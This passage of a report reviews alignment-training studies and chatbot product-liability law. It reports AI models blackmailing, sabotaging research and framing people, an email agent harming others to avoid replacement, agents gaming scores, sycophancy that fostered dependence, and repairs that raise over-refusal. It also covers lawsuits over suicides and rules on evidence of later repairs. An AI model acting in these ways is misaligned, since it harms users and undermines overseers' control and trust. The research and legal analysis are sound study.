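Kutasov and colleagues first generated situations similar to the blackmail test and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on responses in which the assistant behaved well. They then tried responses that also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, and finally conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice. The table shows how often the trained model misbehaved across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

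| Training examples | Amount of text, in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar situations | 30 million | 15% |
| Good behaviour with reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| Good behaviour with reasons, larger set | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users about their own dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice conversations worked as well as the largest set while using about a twenty-eighth as much text, even though the assistant in them only talked to a user and took no actions. The model trained on them also did best in a broader automated assessment. The content of the assistant's responses mattered a great deal. When the team skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of the values it wants its models to have), the rate rose to 19%.

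Training on situations close to the test also made the test less useful for finding the rest of the problem. After Anthropic used such examples to train Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which received the newer training. Kutasov and colleagues still think it sensible to train directly on a narrow fault, such as one jailbreak, where a point patch is all the developer needs.

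Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, isolated the effect of reasons more cleanly. They trained two copies of a small Llama model on different documents before fine-tuning. One set of documents attributed certain cheese preferences to valuing affordability, and the other attributed the same preferences to a liking for American things. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same examples, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics, so the examples alone had not determined what the models learned.

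The team then tried the method on a test in which an email agent learns that its company may replace it and can do harm to prevent this. Training on documents explaining the intended values, and then on ordinary examples, reduced misbehaviour from 68% to 5% in one model with 32 billion weights and from 54% to 7% in another. Fine-tuning without the documents, on examples that included written-out reasoning, reduced it only to 48% and 14%.

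The same study also compared short rules with the same rules expanded by either explanations or many detailed subrules. Both longer versions helped. With the short rules, one model twisted its safety policy to justify a harmful act in 20% of cases. Subrules lowered this to 12% and explanations to 2%. A developer writing rules for medical doses might therefore explain why kidney disease changes a dose rather than list every drug.

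The case for teaching reasons is good, but it rests on two studies that both come from Anthropic's researchers, share three authors and use similar tests. The advantage can also shrink with more data. In one of the models Li and colleagues tested, enough examples with written-out reasoning brought misbehaviour close to zero without the extra documents. Kutasov and colleagues add that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

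### Repairs designed by AI researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents search for repairs to ten failures: sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document or tool result), power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods for a small open model with 2 to 7 billion weights, training it for about 30 minutes at a time, and sharing their results.

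The agents optimised three to five tests for each failure and did not see the test questions. The team measured progress as the share of the remaining gap that a repair closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A rise from 0.60 to 0.70 closes 25% of the gap. The agents' overall score combined all the tests, and it was zero if they failed to improve on any one of them.

On a test hidden from the agents, models trained with the leading methods did better than the untrained model on all ten failures. The methods also mostly reduced bad behaviour in conversations where another AI tried to provoke it, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents optimised for only one test, the improvement did not generalise. A developer that trains against one complaint or one benchmark is likely to have the same problem.

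The repairs were useful but incomplete, with the full system closing 23% to 29% of the gap in the team's comparisons on sycophancy. The best methods also beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers, but the researchers had at most eight hours each and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' winning score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, and picking the best of that many favours lucky ones. About 2.4% of all attempts involved cheating, mostly resubmitting the same model in the hope of a better score.

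Most of the evidence comes from small models, though the team also ran the agents on open models with 32 and 72 billion weights and on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. In that last experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote about 2,400 training examples, and the model trained on them scored 65% on an alignment audit, against 72% for the version Anthropic released. The agent had used the same audit to choose its examples, so 65% may overstate how well the repair works elsewhere. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that when people can't easily judge the work, a result may look convincing and still contain errors that nobody detects.

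Chen and colleagues did not test whether their repairs survive a long period of further training. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) gives some reason for hope. On 144 simulated agent tasks, further training for helpfulness removed only 16% of the gain from safety training. However, this helpfulness training was a milder test than months of reinforcement learning on programming and other work.

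### Unintended changes

Chen and colleagues note that mitigating one failure can worsen another. For example, training a model to behave consistently can reinforce bad habits it already has. In their main experiments, they rejected methods that lowered scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. They also rejected methods that increased over-refusal, but only for the larger models. A repair for a small model could therefore have passed every check and still made it refuse more harmless requests, as some steering methods did in *PatchBench*.

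Suppose the developer of the kidney patient's assistant trains it on conversations that explain why a drug taken at a normal dose can build up in someone whose kidneys work poorly. The assistant might then also ask about liver disease, which no example mentioned, and so prevent injuries that a patch for one drug would miss. But it might also start questioning a nurse who has already supplied the test results, or delay a parent who needs a quick answer about a child's fever. The developer would have to test the new model on other drugs and illnesses, on questions that need an immediate answer, and on behaviour unrelated to medicine.

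## How the design-defect argument is made in lawsuits over chatbots

A lawsuit over a chatbot usually starts with a transcript of one person's conversations. To argue a design defect, the lawyer has to blame a choice the company made in building the chatbot, such as leaving out an age check or training it in a way that favours flattery, and not only what the chatbot said. Lawyers first tried this in October 2024, in a suit over a death. By December 2026, one judge in San Francisco was handling 33 such suits against OpenAI. The families' accounts of the conversations are still allegations.

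### Garcia and the line between an app and its ideas

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. He had spent months chatting with invented characters on the company's app, Character.AI. The company asked Judge Anne Conway of the federal district court in Florida to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's account is true and decides only whether it would support a legal claim.

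In May 2025, Conway let most of the case go ahead. She treated the app as a product only insofar as the claims arose from its defects, not from ideas or expressions within it. The alleged defects included not checking users' ages and not letting users exclude indecent content. In her view, the harmful conversations were possible only because of such defects. The company also argued that free speech protected the characters' words, but Conway was not prepared to hold at that stage that a language model's output is speech.

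Her distinction is easy to apply to an age check, which works the same way whatever the characters write. It is much harder to apply to a chatbot trained to express affection, because that feature exists only in its words.

Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* treats whether the chatbot was a product as still an open question after the ruling. That understates what Conway decided, but her decision does carry limited weight. She ruled only on the pleadings, the case settled before she reached the merits, and her ruling doesn't bind the California judges who have most of the later cases.

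### From Raine to the coordinated cases

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco on August 26, 2025. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. They claim strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death. According to Mondaq, they allege that ChatGPT failed to disengage and that OpenAI's pursuit of engagement conflicted with its safety protocols. They later amended their complaint to allege that OpenAI had instructed the model to refuse to discuss self-harm until 2024, when it replaced that instruction with guidance to stay in the conversation. If they can prove this, they can point to a safer design that OpenAI had already used.

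More suits followed. In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy granted a request to coordinate 12 of them, in San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026). OpenAI supported the request, while the Raines and one other plaintiff opposed it. The request came from the plaintiffs in seven of the suits, and their memorandum describes those seven and the Raines' case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) cautions that such a motion is naturally partisan, but it sets out the theory clearly. All eight suits allege a defective design and inadequate warnings, and none alleges a manufacturing defect. The plaintiffs blame five features for making users psychologically dependent:

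- a persistent memory that collected intimate personal details
- human-like mannerisms that suggested empathy
- sycophancy that mirrored and affirmed the user's emotions
- a tendency to press for further turns of conversation
- constant availability, which could displace human relationships

Coordination favours arguments about design because plaintiffs must show that their cases share questions of fact or law. They therefore emphasise what every user received, not what ChatGPT told each person. In their memorandum, they relied on a 1992 decision in which an appeal court allowed some 600 suits over breast implants to be coordinated, even though the implants had different makers and designs. The ChatGPT plaintiffs could argue that their cases have more in common, since all eight concern GPT-4o. But a shared design doesn't prove that the design caused each injury, and the eight people ranged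 from a boy of 16 to men of 48.

The plaintiffs also say that all the deaths and other harms occurred in or after April 2025, the month OpenAI released its sycophantic update. But the update can explain at most some of the cases. Adam Raine died on April 11, about two weeks before the release, so his parents have to show that GPT-4o already had the flaw. Plaintiffs whose relatives died months later have to show that the flaw remained after OpenAI rolled the update back.

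### OpenAI's safeguards in long conversations

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post called *Helping people when they need it most*. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that the post outlined planned improvements, such as refining how ChatGPT blocks content and making emergency services easier to reach. OpenAI also acknowledged in the post that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training could degrade as a conversation grew. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when someone first mentioned suicide, but give an answer that violated its safeguards many messages later.

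This is a nearby failure in which only the length of the conversation differs. After training, the model responded well to a first mention of suicide, but it did not reliably do so by the two-hundredth message. OpenAI's description also supports the plaintiffs' choice to allege a design defect, because it describes a weakness of the model in general and not a fault in one copy.

OpenAI added parental controls in September 2025. In October, *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* reported that an updated GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted 91% of the time on more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77% for the previous GPT-5. Clinicians who compared answers to such conversations found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the updated model than from GPT-4o. OpenAI estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in long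 conversations it had chosen because they were likely to go wrong.

How reassuring that last figure is depends on what OpenAI counted. If a model handles 95% of whole conversations properly, one difficult conversation in 20 goes wrong. If it handles 95% of individual responses properly, and failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure in 20 risky responses is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

These are still substantial improvements on hard tests, but not all later models have maintained them. In simulated self-harm conversations, OpenAI's August 2026 model, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave a smaller share of acceptable responses than its predecessor. Whether jurors may hear about changes made after an injury is a separate legal question.

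### Whether a safer design was available

A safer design helps the plaintiffs only if it was feasible, worth its cost and capable of preventing the injury. The Raines also rely on the consumer expectations test, which doesn't require them to propose a safer design, but they would probably propose one anyway.

The Raines asked the court to order that ChatGPT automatically end conversations when a user discusses self-harm, and that it refuse questions about methods no matter how users try to persuade it. They also asked for age checks and parental controls. The table lists designs that plaintiffs could propose for each alleged defect.

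| Alleged defect | Possible safer design | Evidence that it is feasible | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of intimate details | Switch memory off for minors | Memory is a product feature that software can disable | Memory can also reveal danger that builds up over several conversations |
| Human-like manner | Use a plainer style | Some users found GPT-5 too formal | A cold answer may put off someone who needs help |
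| Sycophancy | Train against it directly | GPT-5 scored about a third as high as GPT-4o on OpenAI's sycophancy test | GPT-5 came out four months after Adam Raine died |
| Pressing for more turns | Stop inviting replies, and suggest breaks | ChatGPT now has break reminders | Users can ignore a reminder |
| Constant availability | Limit the length of sessions | Timers are simple to build | The limit would affect a great many people who are in no danger |
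| Continuing after signs of suicidal intent | End the conversation and show sources of help | OpenAI allegedly blocked requests for copyrighted material | Ending it may isolate a person in crisis |

The claim about constant availability looks like the weakest of these. Availability at any hour is much of what makes an assistant useful, so a time limit would make it less useful to nearly every user. The claim about sycophancy is stronger, since few people would miss sycophantic answers. OpenAI could reply that the methods it used to reduce sycophancy in GPT-5 were not ready in early 2025. The plaintiffs would then need internal documents showing that OpenAI could have used those methods earlier, or a competitor's model that was less sycophantic at the time.

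### Ending conversations about self-harm

The Raines allege that OpenAI already had the technology to stop a conversation, because it blocked users who asked for copyrighted material. The comparison shows that ChatGPT could withhold an answer, but not that it could reliably tell when it should. A request for a song's lyrics is fairly easy to recognise, but a question about suicide could come from a novelist, a nurse or someone in danger. Mistakenly blocking a user is also more serious when the subject is suicide, because a person in distress may have nobody else to talk to that night, while lyrics can be found elsewhere.

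Both sides could cite a competitor's product. In August 2025, Anthropic allowed some Claude models to end conversations with persistently abusive users. The feature was clearly feasible, but Anthropic told the models not to use it when someone might be at imminent risk of self-harm. OpenAI could cite that instruction as evidence that a careful developer might choose to keep the conversation going. The Raines could answer that this choice is defensible only if the model keeps responding safely, and OpenAI has admitted that its safeguards could weaken.

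When a chatbot has hundreds of millions of users, even a small error rate can affect millions of people. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Suppose a classifier ends every conversation it flags, and that it recognises 90% of these people and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else (both rates are invented). Each week it would end conversations for about 1.1 million people at risk and 8 million who were not, so only 12% of its interventions would be justified.

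A narrower rule could do much better. If ChatGPT intervened only after several strong signals in one conversation, it might reach 60% of the people at risk and wrongly flag 0.01% of the rest. It would stop about 720,000 conversations correctly and 80,000 by mistake, so 90% of its interventions would be justified. It could also bring in a person instead of just ending the conversation.

The Raines have evidence that a rule of this kind would have reached their son. They allege that OpenAI's own moderation system flagged 377 messages in his conversations for self-harm, including 23 with more than 90% confidence. If so, OpenAI already had a detector and needed only to add a response. That makes a narrow intervention a stronger proposal than ending every conversation that mentions self-harm. Nobody can be sure that it would have saved his life, but the law requires the Raines to show only that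 it probably would have.

### Whether ChatGPT is a product or a service

OpenAI's first defence is that product liability law does not apply to the claims at all. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that the company calls ChatGPT a service in its court filings. The argument has some force, because ChatGPT writes each answer for the person who asked, much as an adviser does, and the user receives no physical object. The plaintiffs can reply that ChatGPT, unlike an adviser, gives millions of people the same memory feature and the same trained behaviour. The service argument therefore seems stronger against a complaint about one piece of advice than against one about a feature that every user receives.

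If OpenAI wins this point, it still has to answer the negligence claims. Jurors would consider whether it took reasonable care, and a cheap safeguard it chose not to use would count against it in much the same way. But the plaintiffs could no longer rely on consumers' expectations, and OpenAI would no longer have to prove that its design's benefits outweighed its risks.

Congress could settle the question by statute. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee. The bill would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers under federal law for defective design and inadequate warnings, among other failings. It will lapse unless both houses pass it before January 3, 2027.

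### Misuse and other causes

OpenAI blamed misuse when it answered the Raines' lawsuit in November 2025. It said Adam had broken its terms, which required parental consent for minors and prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm or getting around its safety measures. It also said that he had been at risk for years before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

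The argument from the terms is fairly weak under California law, which holds a maker responsible for uses it could reasonably foresee. OpenAI surely knew that teenagers used ChatGPT without asking their parents. The argument from the history of earlier risk is stronger, because a defect must be a substantial factor in causing an injury. But it need not be the only factor, and a design that is dangerous mainly to vulnerable people can still be defective if the maker should have expected them to use it. The 100 referrals help OpenAI show that its safeguards often worked, but they also suggest that the model repeatedly detected the danger and then continued the conversation.

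A developer can argue more generally that nobody can trace a particular answer to a particular design choice. Memory, training and the user's own words all contribute to it. Plaintiffs can respond with an experiment, provided the developer has kept the old weights. An expert would give the model the conversation up to the harmful answer several hundred times with memory on, then repeat this with memory off. Suppose the harmful answer appears in 12% of the first set of runs and 3% of the second. The share of such answers that would not have occurred without memory is about

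(12 − 3) / 12 = 75%

In a civil case, the plaintiff usually has to show only that a claim is more likely true than not. By that standard, a feature that more than doubles the failure rate probably caused the answer. Plaintiffs who could run this test but don't may weaken their case, as happened to Millentine Coates when nobody took her airbag module apart.

The experiment works best when the claim is about a single answer. Over months of conversation, each answer influences what the person writes next, and no expert can test how that person would have replied to different answers. A plaintiff who says that ChatGPT gradually made someone dependent or delusional will need other evidence, such as psychiatric testimony and comparisons between groups of users. Those claims will probably be harder to prove than a claim about one dangerous response.

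### The Florida State University suits

OpenAI's defence is stronger when the user harmed others. Three suits allege that ChatGPT contributed to the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. In October 2026, OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss them, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. The company argued that chatbots are not liable when criminals use factual information, and that ChatGPT is not a product, much less a defective one. In an earlier motion in one of the suits, described in Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, it said it could not have foreseen the attack and had no obligation to alert people to it.

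A design that withheld ordinary facts would do badly under the risk-utility test. It would refuse many people with innocent reasons for asking, and it might prevent little harm because someone planning a crime could often find the same facts elsewhere. The plaintiffs would do better to propose a system that connects warning signs across a user's conversations and sends the most worrying cases to a human reviewer. OpenAI now combines safety signals from several conversations, which suggests such a system is feasible. But the plaintiffs would still have to show that OpenAI could have built it by early 2025, and that what the shooter wrote would have triggered it in time.

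OpenAI's point about factual information also resembles Judge Conway's distinction in *Garcia* between the app and what is expressed in it. A claim that ChatGPT should not have stated a fact looks like a complaint about expression, while a claim that it ignored repeated signs of violent intent looks more like a complaint about the app itself.

One of the newer San Francisco suits challenges both the ideas ChatGPT expressed and its response to a user in distress. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. According to The San Francisco Focal, his family alleges that ChatGPT took on the role of a philosophy mentor, introduced dark ideas unprompted to keep him engaged, and neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services when he spoke of suicide. The defence could argue that the philosophical content is protected speech, since many books discuss the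 same ideas. The alleged failure to respond to his distress concerns the product's behaviour rather than its ideas, and the family can propose a more specific safer design to address it.

His death also came eight months after OpenAI's post about long conversations. If the allegations are true, the repairs OpenAI announced in 2025 did not prevent a similar failure. The family could argue that the flaw was therefore not limited to GPT-4o, while OpenAI could argue that even a much improved system cannot prevent every death.

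### Where the cases stood in December 2026

Families suing OpenAI are still finding out whether the law can hold the company responsible, according to KQED's December 1 report, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*. Judge Ethan Schulman now has the coordinated cases, in which Microsoft is also a defendant. Whether ChatGPT is a product remains one of the main disputes, and there appears to be no ruling yet on whether its design was defective. Schulman approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August, as MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports. The plaintiffs' lawyers told him in July that they expected at least 50 suits, and Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, suggests that the litigation could last for years.

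State and federal courts could reach different conclusions about the same ChatGPT design. *Lyons v. OpenAI*, a federal case, concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. His estate alleges that ChatGPT's design contributed to his death. A separate state suit concerns his mother's death. OpenAI wanted the federal case halted in favor of the state one, but Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026. He found "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve everything in the federal one, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). His order was procedural and did not address whether ChatGPT was defective.

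Plaintiffs are also using the argument outside suicide cases and against other companies. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a man who alleges that inaccurate medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of the woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence. These cases are closer to that of the man with kidney disease, and a safer design is easier to describe for them. The assistant could first ask about the patient's condition, or refer the person to a doctor. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* reports that a product liability suit over Gemini on a 13-year-old's school laptop reached a federal court in California in November.

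State governments have sued on grounds that may avoid the problem of alternative designs. Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, and Florida had done so in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety. The states point to sycophancy and imitated emotion as evidence that the company tried to make users dependent. But a state that accuses a company of misleading the public mainly has to compare what the company promised with what it sold, and it can do that without showing how anyone could have built a safer chatbot.

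Social media cases offer some encouragement to the families' lawyers. In March 2026, juries in New Mexico and California found prominent platforms liable for harm to minors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026). The comparison is imperfect because social networks mostly display what other people post, so plaintiffs can criticise a feature such as endless scrolling without challenging the posts themselves. A chatbot company's own model writes the harmful words, which makes the company look more responsible for them but also makes the design harder to separate from the speech.

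## What the law makes of the repair itself

People suing over GPT-4o would like jurors to know that a later model, GPT-5, was much less sycophantic, because this suggests that a safer design was possible. Whether jurors may hear about a later repair depends on the court and the legal claim.

### Repairs as evidence in federal court

Federal courts follow Rule 407, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Federal Rules of Evidence*. If a company takes a measure that would have made an earlier injury less likely, the injured person can't use that measure to prove negligence, a defective design or the need for a warning. The main reason is that companies might put off repairs if a repair counted as an admission. A repair is also weak proof of earlier fault, since a careful company may improve a product that was already reasonably safe.

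The judge can still admit evidence of the repair for other purposes, such as contradicting a witness or, if the defendant disputes it, proving that a precaution was feasible. Suppose OpenAI argued in a federal case that nobody could have made GPT-4o less sycophantic in early 2025. Because that disputes feasibility, the judge could let jurors hear how soon GPT-5 followed. To keep that evidence out, OpenAI could concede that a less sycophantic model was feasible and argue instead that it would have been worse in other ways.

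The rule covers only measures that a company takes after the injury, not earlier changes, even if the company made them after designing the product, according to a 1997 committee note in Justia's *Rule 407*. OpenAI added parental controls to ChatGPT after Adam Raine's death, so they count as a later measure in his parents' case. But the controls came before Mathias Habib's death, so the rule would not exclude them in his family's case.

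Developers also change their assistants so often that many repairs follow an injury the company doesn't know about. The rule's wording covers these repairs too. But fear of creating evidence can't have discouraged a company from making a change if it knew of no injury, so there is a reasonable argument for letting jurors hear about these repairs.

### The gearbox in *Ault*

State courts have their own rules. California's section 1151, in FindLaw's *California Code, Evidence Code*, excludes later repairs as proof of "negligence or culpable conduct" but doesn't mention defective products. The Supreme Court of California settled what that omission means in *Ault v. International Harvester Co* (1974).

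In November 1964, Darrell Ault was a passenger in an off-road vehicle called a Scout when it plunged 500 feet into a canyon. It had been travelling at 10 to 15 miles an hour. Neither Ault nor the driver could remember the accident. The gearbox had broken, which Ault blamed on metal fatigue in its aluminium alloy. The manufacturer said the impact had broken it. In 1967 the manufacturer began making the gearbox from malleable iron. The jurors heard about this change and awarded Ault $700,000.

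The court upheld the award. Justice Mosk reasoned that section 1151 did not apply because someone suing under strict liability doesn't have to prove negligence or culpable conduct. He also thought it unrealistic that a company making tens of thousands of vehicles would leave a defect in place, and risk many more lawsuits, to avoid having a repair used as evidence against it.

Justice Clark dissented. He wrote that companies change products to cut costs or improve sales as well as to make them safer, and that carmakers make hundreds of changes to a model every year. Jurors who hear about only one of those changes may give it too much weight. His point applies strongly to AI assistants. GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in far more than sycophancy, so its release alone would prove little. OpenAI's statement that it had trained GPT-5 directly against sycophancy is much better evidence.

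Since a 1997 amendment, federal judges have excluded later repairs as proof of a product defect, but many state courts have declined to follow. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Rule 407 Subsequent remedial measures* (1980) expressly lets a plaintiff use a repair to prove a dangerous defect. Texas has the federal rule, but *Rule 407 Texas Rules of Evidence* also allows a maker's written notice to a purchaser about a defect to be used as proof of that defect.

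| Court | Can a later repair prove a design defect? | Can it prove negligence? |
|---|---|---|
| Federal | No | No |
| California | Yes, in a strict liability claim | No |
| Hawaii | Yes | No |
| Texas | No, but a written notice of the defect can | No |

Jurors in the coordinated San Francisco cases could therefore hear about GPT-5 as evidence of a defect in GPT-4o, while jurors in the federal *Lyons* case normally could not. If OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service succeeds, the families lose their main way to tell jurors about later repairs.

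### A quiet patch or a documented redesign

Suppose a developer discovers that its assistant recommends dangerous drug doses to people with kidney disease. The developer could add a line to the system prompt and tell nobody, or it could find the cause, redesign the assistant, test both versions and publish the results.

The rules on later repairs treat a point patch and a redesign alike, but a redesign produces more records. The developer's files would show how often the old version failed and why, and that a safer version was possible with a known rate of over-refusal. Federal courts have often treated an internal investigation as separate from the repair that follows it, so Rule 407 might not keep the analysis from a jury. A lawyer who considered only past injuries might well recommend the patch for this reason.

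The advice changes once future injuries are considered. If a patch leaves the cause in place, another injury may soon follow. Because the patch came before that injury, neither the federal nor the California rule excludes it, and it helps to prove that the developer knew of the danger. The rules therefore protect each patch only in cases brought by people who were hurt before it.

A rough calculation shows when a redesign pays for itself. *The figures are invented.* Twenty people have already been injured, and evidence of the redesign raises each one's chance of winning by 15 percentage points. The developer should expect to lose

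20 × 0.15 = 3 more cases

The redesign prevents 12 injuries a year, and 30% of those people would have won. The developer avoids losing

12 × 0.30 = 3.6 cases a year

Leaving aside engineering costs, the developer recovers the legal cost of the redesign in ten months if every case costs the same. But if it plans to retire the model in six months, the redesign saves it only 1.8 cases. Mosk had in mind companies that sell the same product for years. A developer that replaces its models every few months has less financial reason to repair the current one, especially if the next model doesn't share the fault. Punitive damages, which juries can award against a company that knowingly leaves people in danger, give the developer more reason to make the repair.

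### Duties after release in the United States

A developer may also owe something to people who are already using the product. Under section 10 of the Restatement (Third), a seller must warn about a danger it discovers after the sale if a reasonable seller would do so. Four conditions have to hold:

- The seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk.
- It can identify the people to warn, and they probably don't know about the risk.
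- It can reach them, and they can act on the warning.
- The risk is serious enough to justify the burden of warning them.

The maker of a twenty-year-old machine may not know who owns it, but an assistant's developer can notify every account holder within hours, and its records may show who asked about doses. The last condition is harder to judge. Users notified of every known failure would soon stop reading the notices, so the developer would have to save warnings for serious risks. Not every state accepts this duty to warn.

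Section 11 is narrower, making a seller liable for failing to recall a product only if a government ordered the recall, or if the seller started one voluntarily and carried it out carelessly. This limit spares makers the cost of retrieving goods they have already sold. It fits an assistant badly, because the developer runs the software itself and can withdraw a version without asking customers to return anything. A court could also reason that the developer supplies the product again with every conversation. On that view, a developer that kept answering dosing questions after discovering the fault would be supplying a defective product again, and the limits in section 11 would hardly matter.

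### The European Union's directive

European law deals with this continuing control directly. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) gives December 9, 2026 as the deadline for member states to write the new product liability rules into national law. The rules apply to products that reach the market after that date. If a state misses the deadline, a person there generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company, although judges must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as possible. Protection could therefore start later in some countries than in others.

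The European Union's adopted text, *Liability for defective products* (2024), settles that software is a product, even when the customer uses it over the internet as a service, and that the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Liability is strict and covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, but not financial loss, invasion of privacy or discrimination on their own.

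Information, however, is not a product. In 2021 the Court of Justice of the European Union held, under the old law, that a newspaper was not defective just because its health column gave harmful advice about a horseradish treatment. A developer could argue that a wrong dose is bad information of the same kind. The patient could reply that a columnist wrote the horseradish advice, while the assistant's answer came from running software. He could add that, under the directive's preamble, a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. The patient seems to have the better argument, but the directive is too new for a ruling.

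A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Judges must consider the needs of the people it is meant for and whether it can keep learning after release. Warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe, so a defective assistant would still be defective if it came with a notice that it makes mistakes. The preamble also keeps a version of the *Boston Scientific* rule, which covers products from the same series as one already proven defective.

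The directive's treatment of repairs falls between the Californian and federal rules. Judges must consider a recall or other safety measure, but the measure does not create a presumption that the product was defective. Judges also cannot find an older version defective solely because a better version or an update came later. A European court could hear evidence about GPT-5 in a case over GPT-4o, but the claimant would also need other evidence.

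### Updates, and the lack of them

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. An AI developer will seldom be able to use this defence. Under the directive, a product stays within its manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can send it updates. During that time, the manufacturer cannot use the defence if the defect comes from software, an update, or the lack of an update needed to maintain safety.

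The preamble adds that the directive creates no duty to supply updates. A developer may leave a known failure unrepaired, but it must pay for the harm if the product is unsafe without the repair. The developer of the dosing assistant could not defend itself by showing that the model was safe by the standards of its release date.

A developer also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available, though member states may limit this defence. The knowledge that counts includes anything learned while the product was under the developer's control. Once researchers publish a way to find a failure, the developer can hardly argue, if that failure later injures someone, that nobody could have discovered it.

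An update can bring an old model under the new rules, because a substantially modified product counts as newly released on the day of the modification. Unless product safety law sets a different threshold, a modification is substantial only if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes an existing one or increases the risk. An update like the sycophantic version of GPT-4o might qualify, but a patch that only removes a danger probably would not.

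### Disclosure and presumptions

A claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can require the developer to disclose relevant evidence. The judge must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. The developer may have to create new documents by compiling or classifying its records. A judge could perhaps order a count of dangerous doses before and after a patch, even if the developer had never counted them.

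If the developer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The same presumption applies if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. The directive's example is an exploding glass bottle, where nobody would dispute the defect. A dose five times too high might qualify, but the developer would probably dispute it.

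The man with kidney disease might do better with another presumption, which applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The preamble gives machine learning as an example. He would not have to explain how the model works, but he would have to show that a defect was likely, for instance by having an expert repeat his question and get the same dangerous dose many times. The developer could then try to rebut the presumption with its own tests, so it has a reason to keep good ones.

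de Boiscuillé (2026), in *New product liability in the Age of AI*, considers the reform only partly suited to the evidence and economics of digital products. But compared with the American cases, it gives the injured person considerably more help. In Europe, a developer that chose the quiet patch to avoid creating documents could face an order to produce them, and a presumption against it if it refused.

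### What regulators ask for beyond the patch

Courts usually become involved after someone has been hurt and has sued, but the EU's AI Act requires companies to act sooner. If a high-risk system breaks the Act's requirements, its provider must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. The provider must report a serious incident, such as a death or serious harm to health, normally within 15 days, or 10 if someone has died. It must also investigate, and until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could obscure the cause. A hasty patch that overwrote the only copy of the faulty version could break that rule. The Act set August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it.

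General-purpose assistants are not automatically high-risk, but separate duties apply to the most capable models underneath them. The developers of those models must record serious incidents and possible corrective measures, and report them without undue delay. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for these developers, a report should include the chain of events, a root cause analysis, any safeguards that failed and the developer's response. A developer that had only blocked the reported prompt would struggle to complete the root cause analysis.

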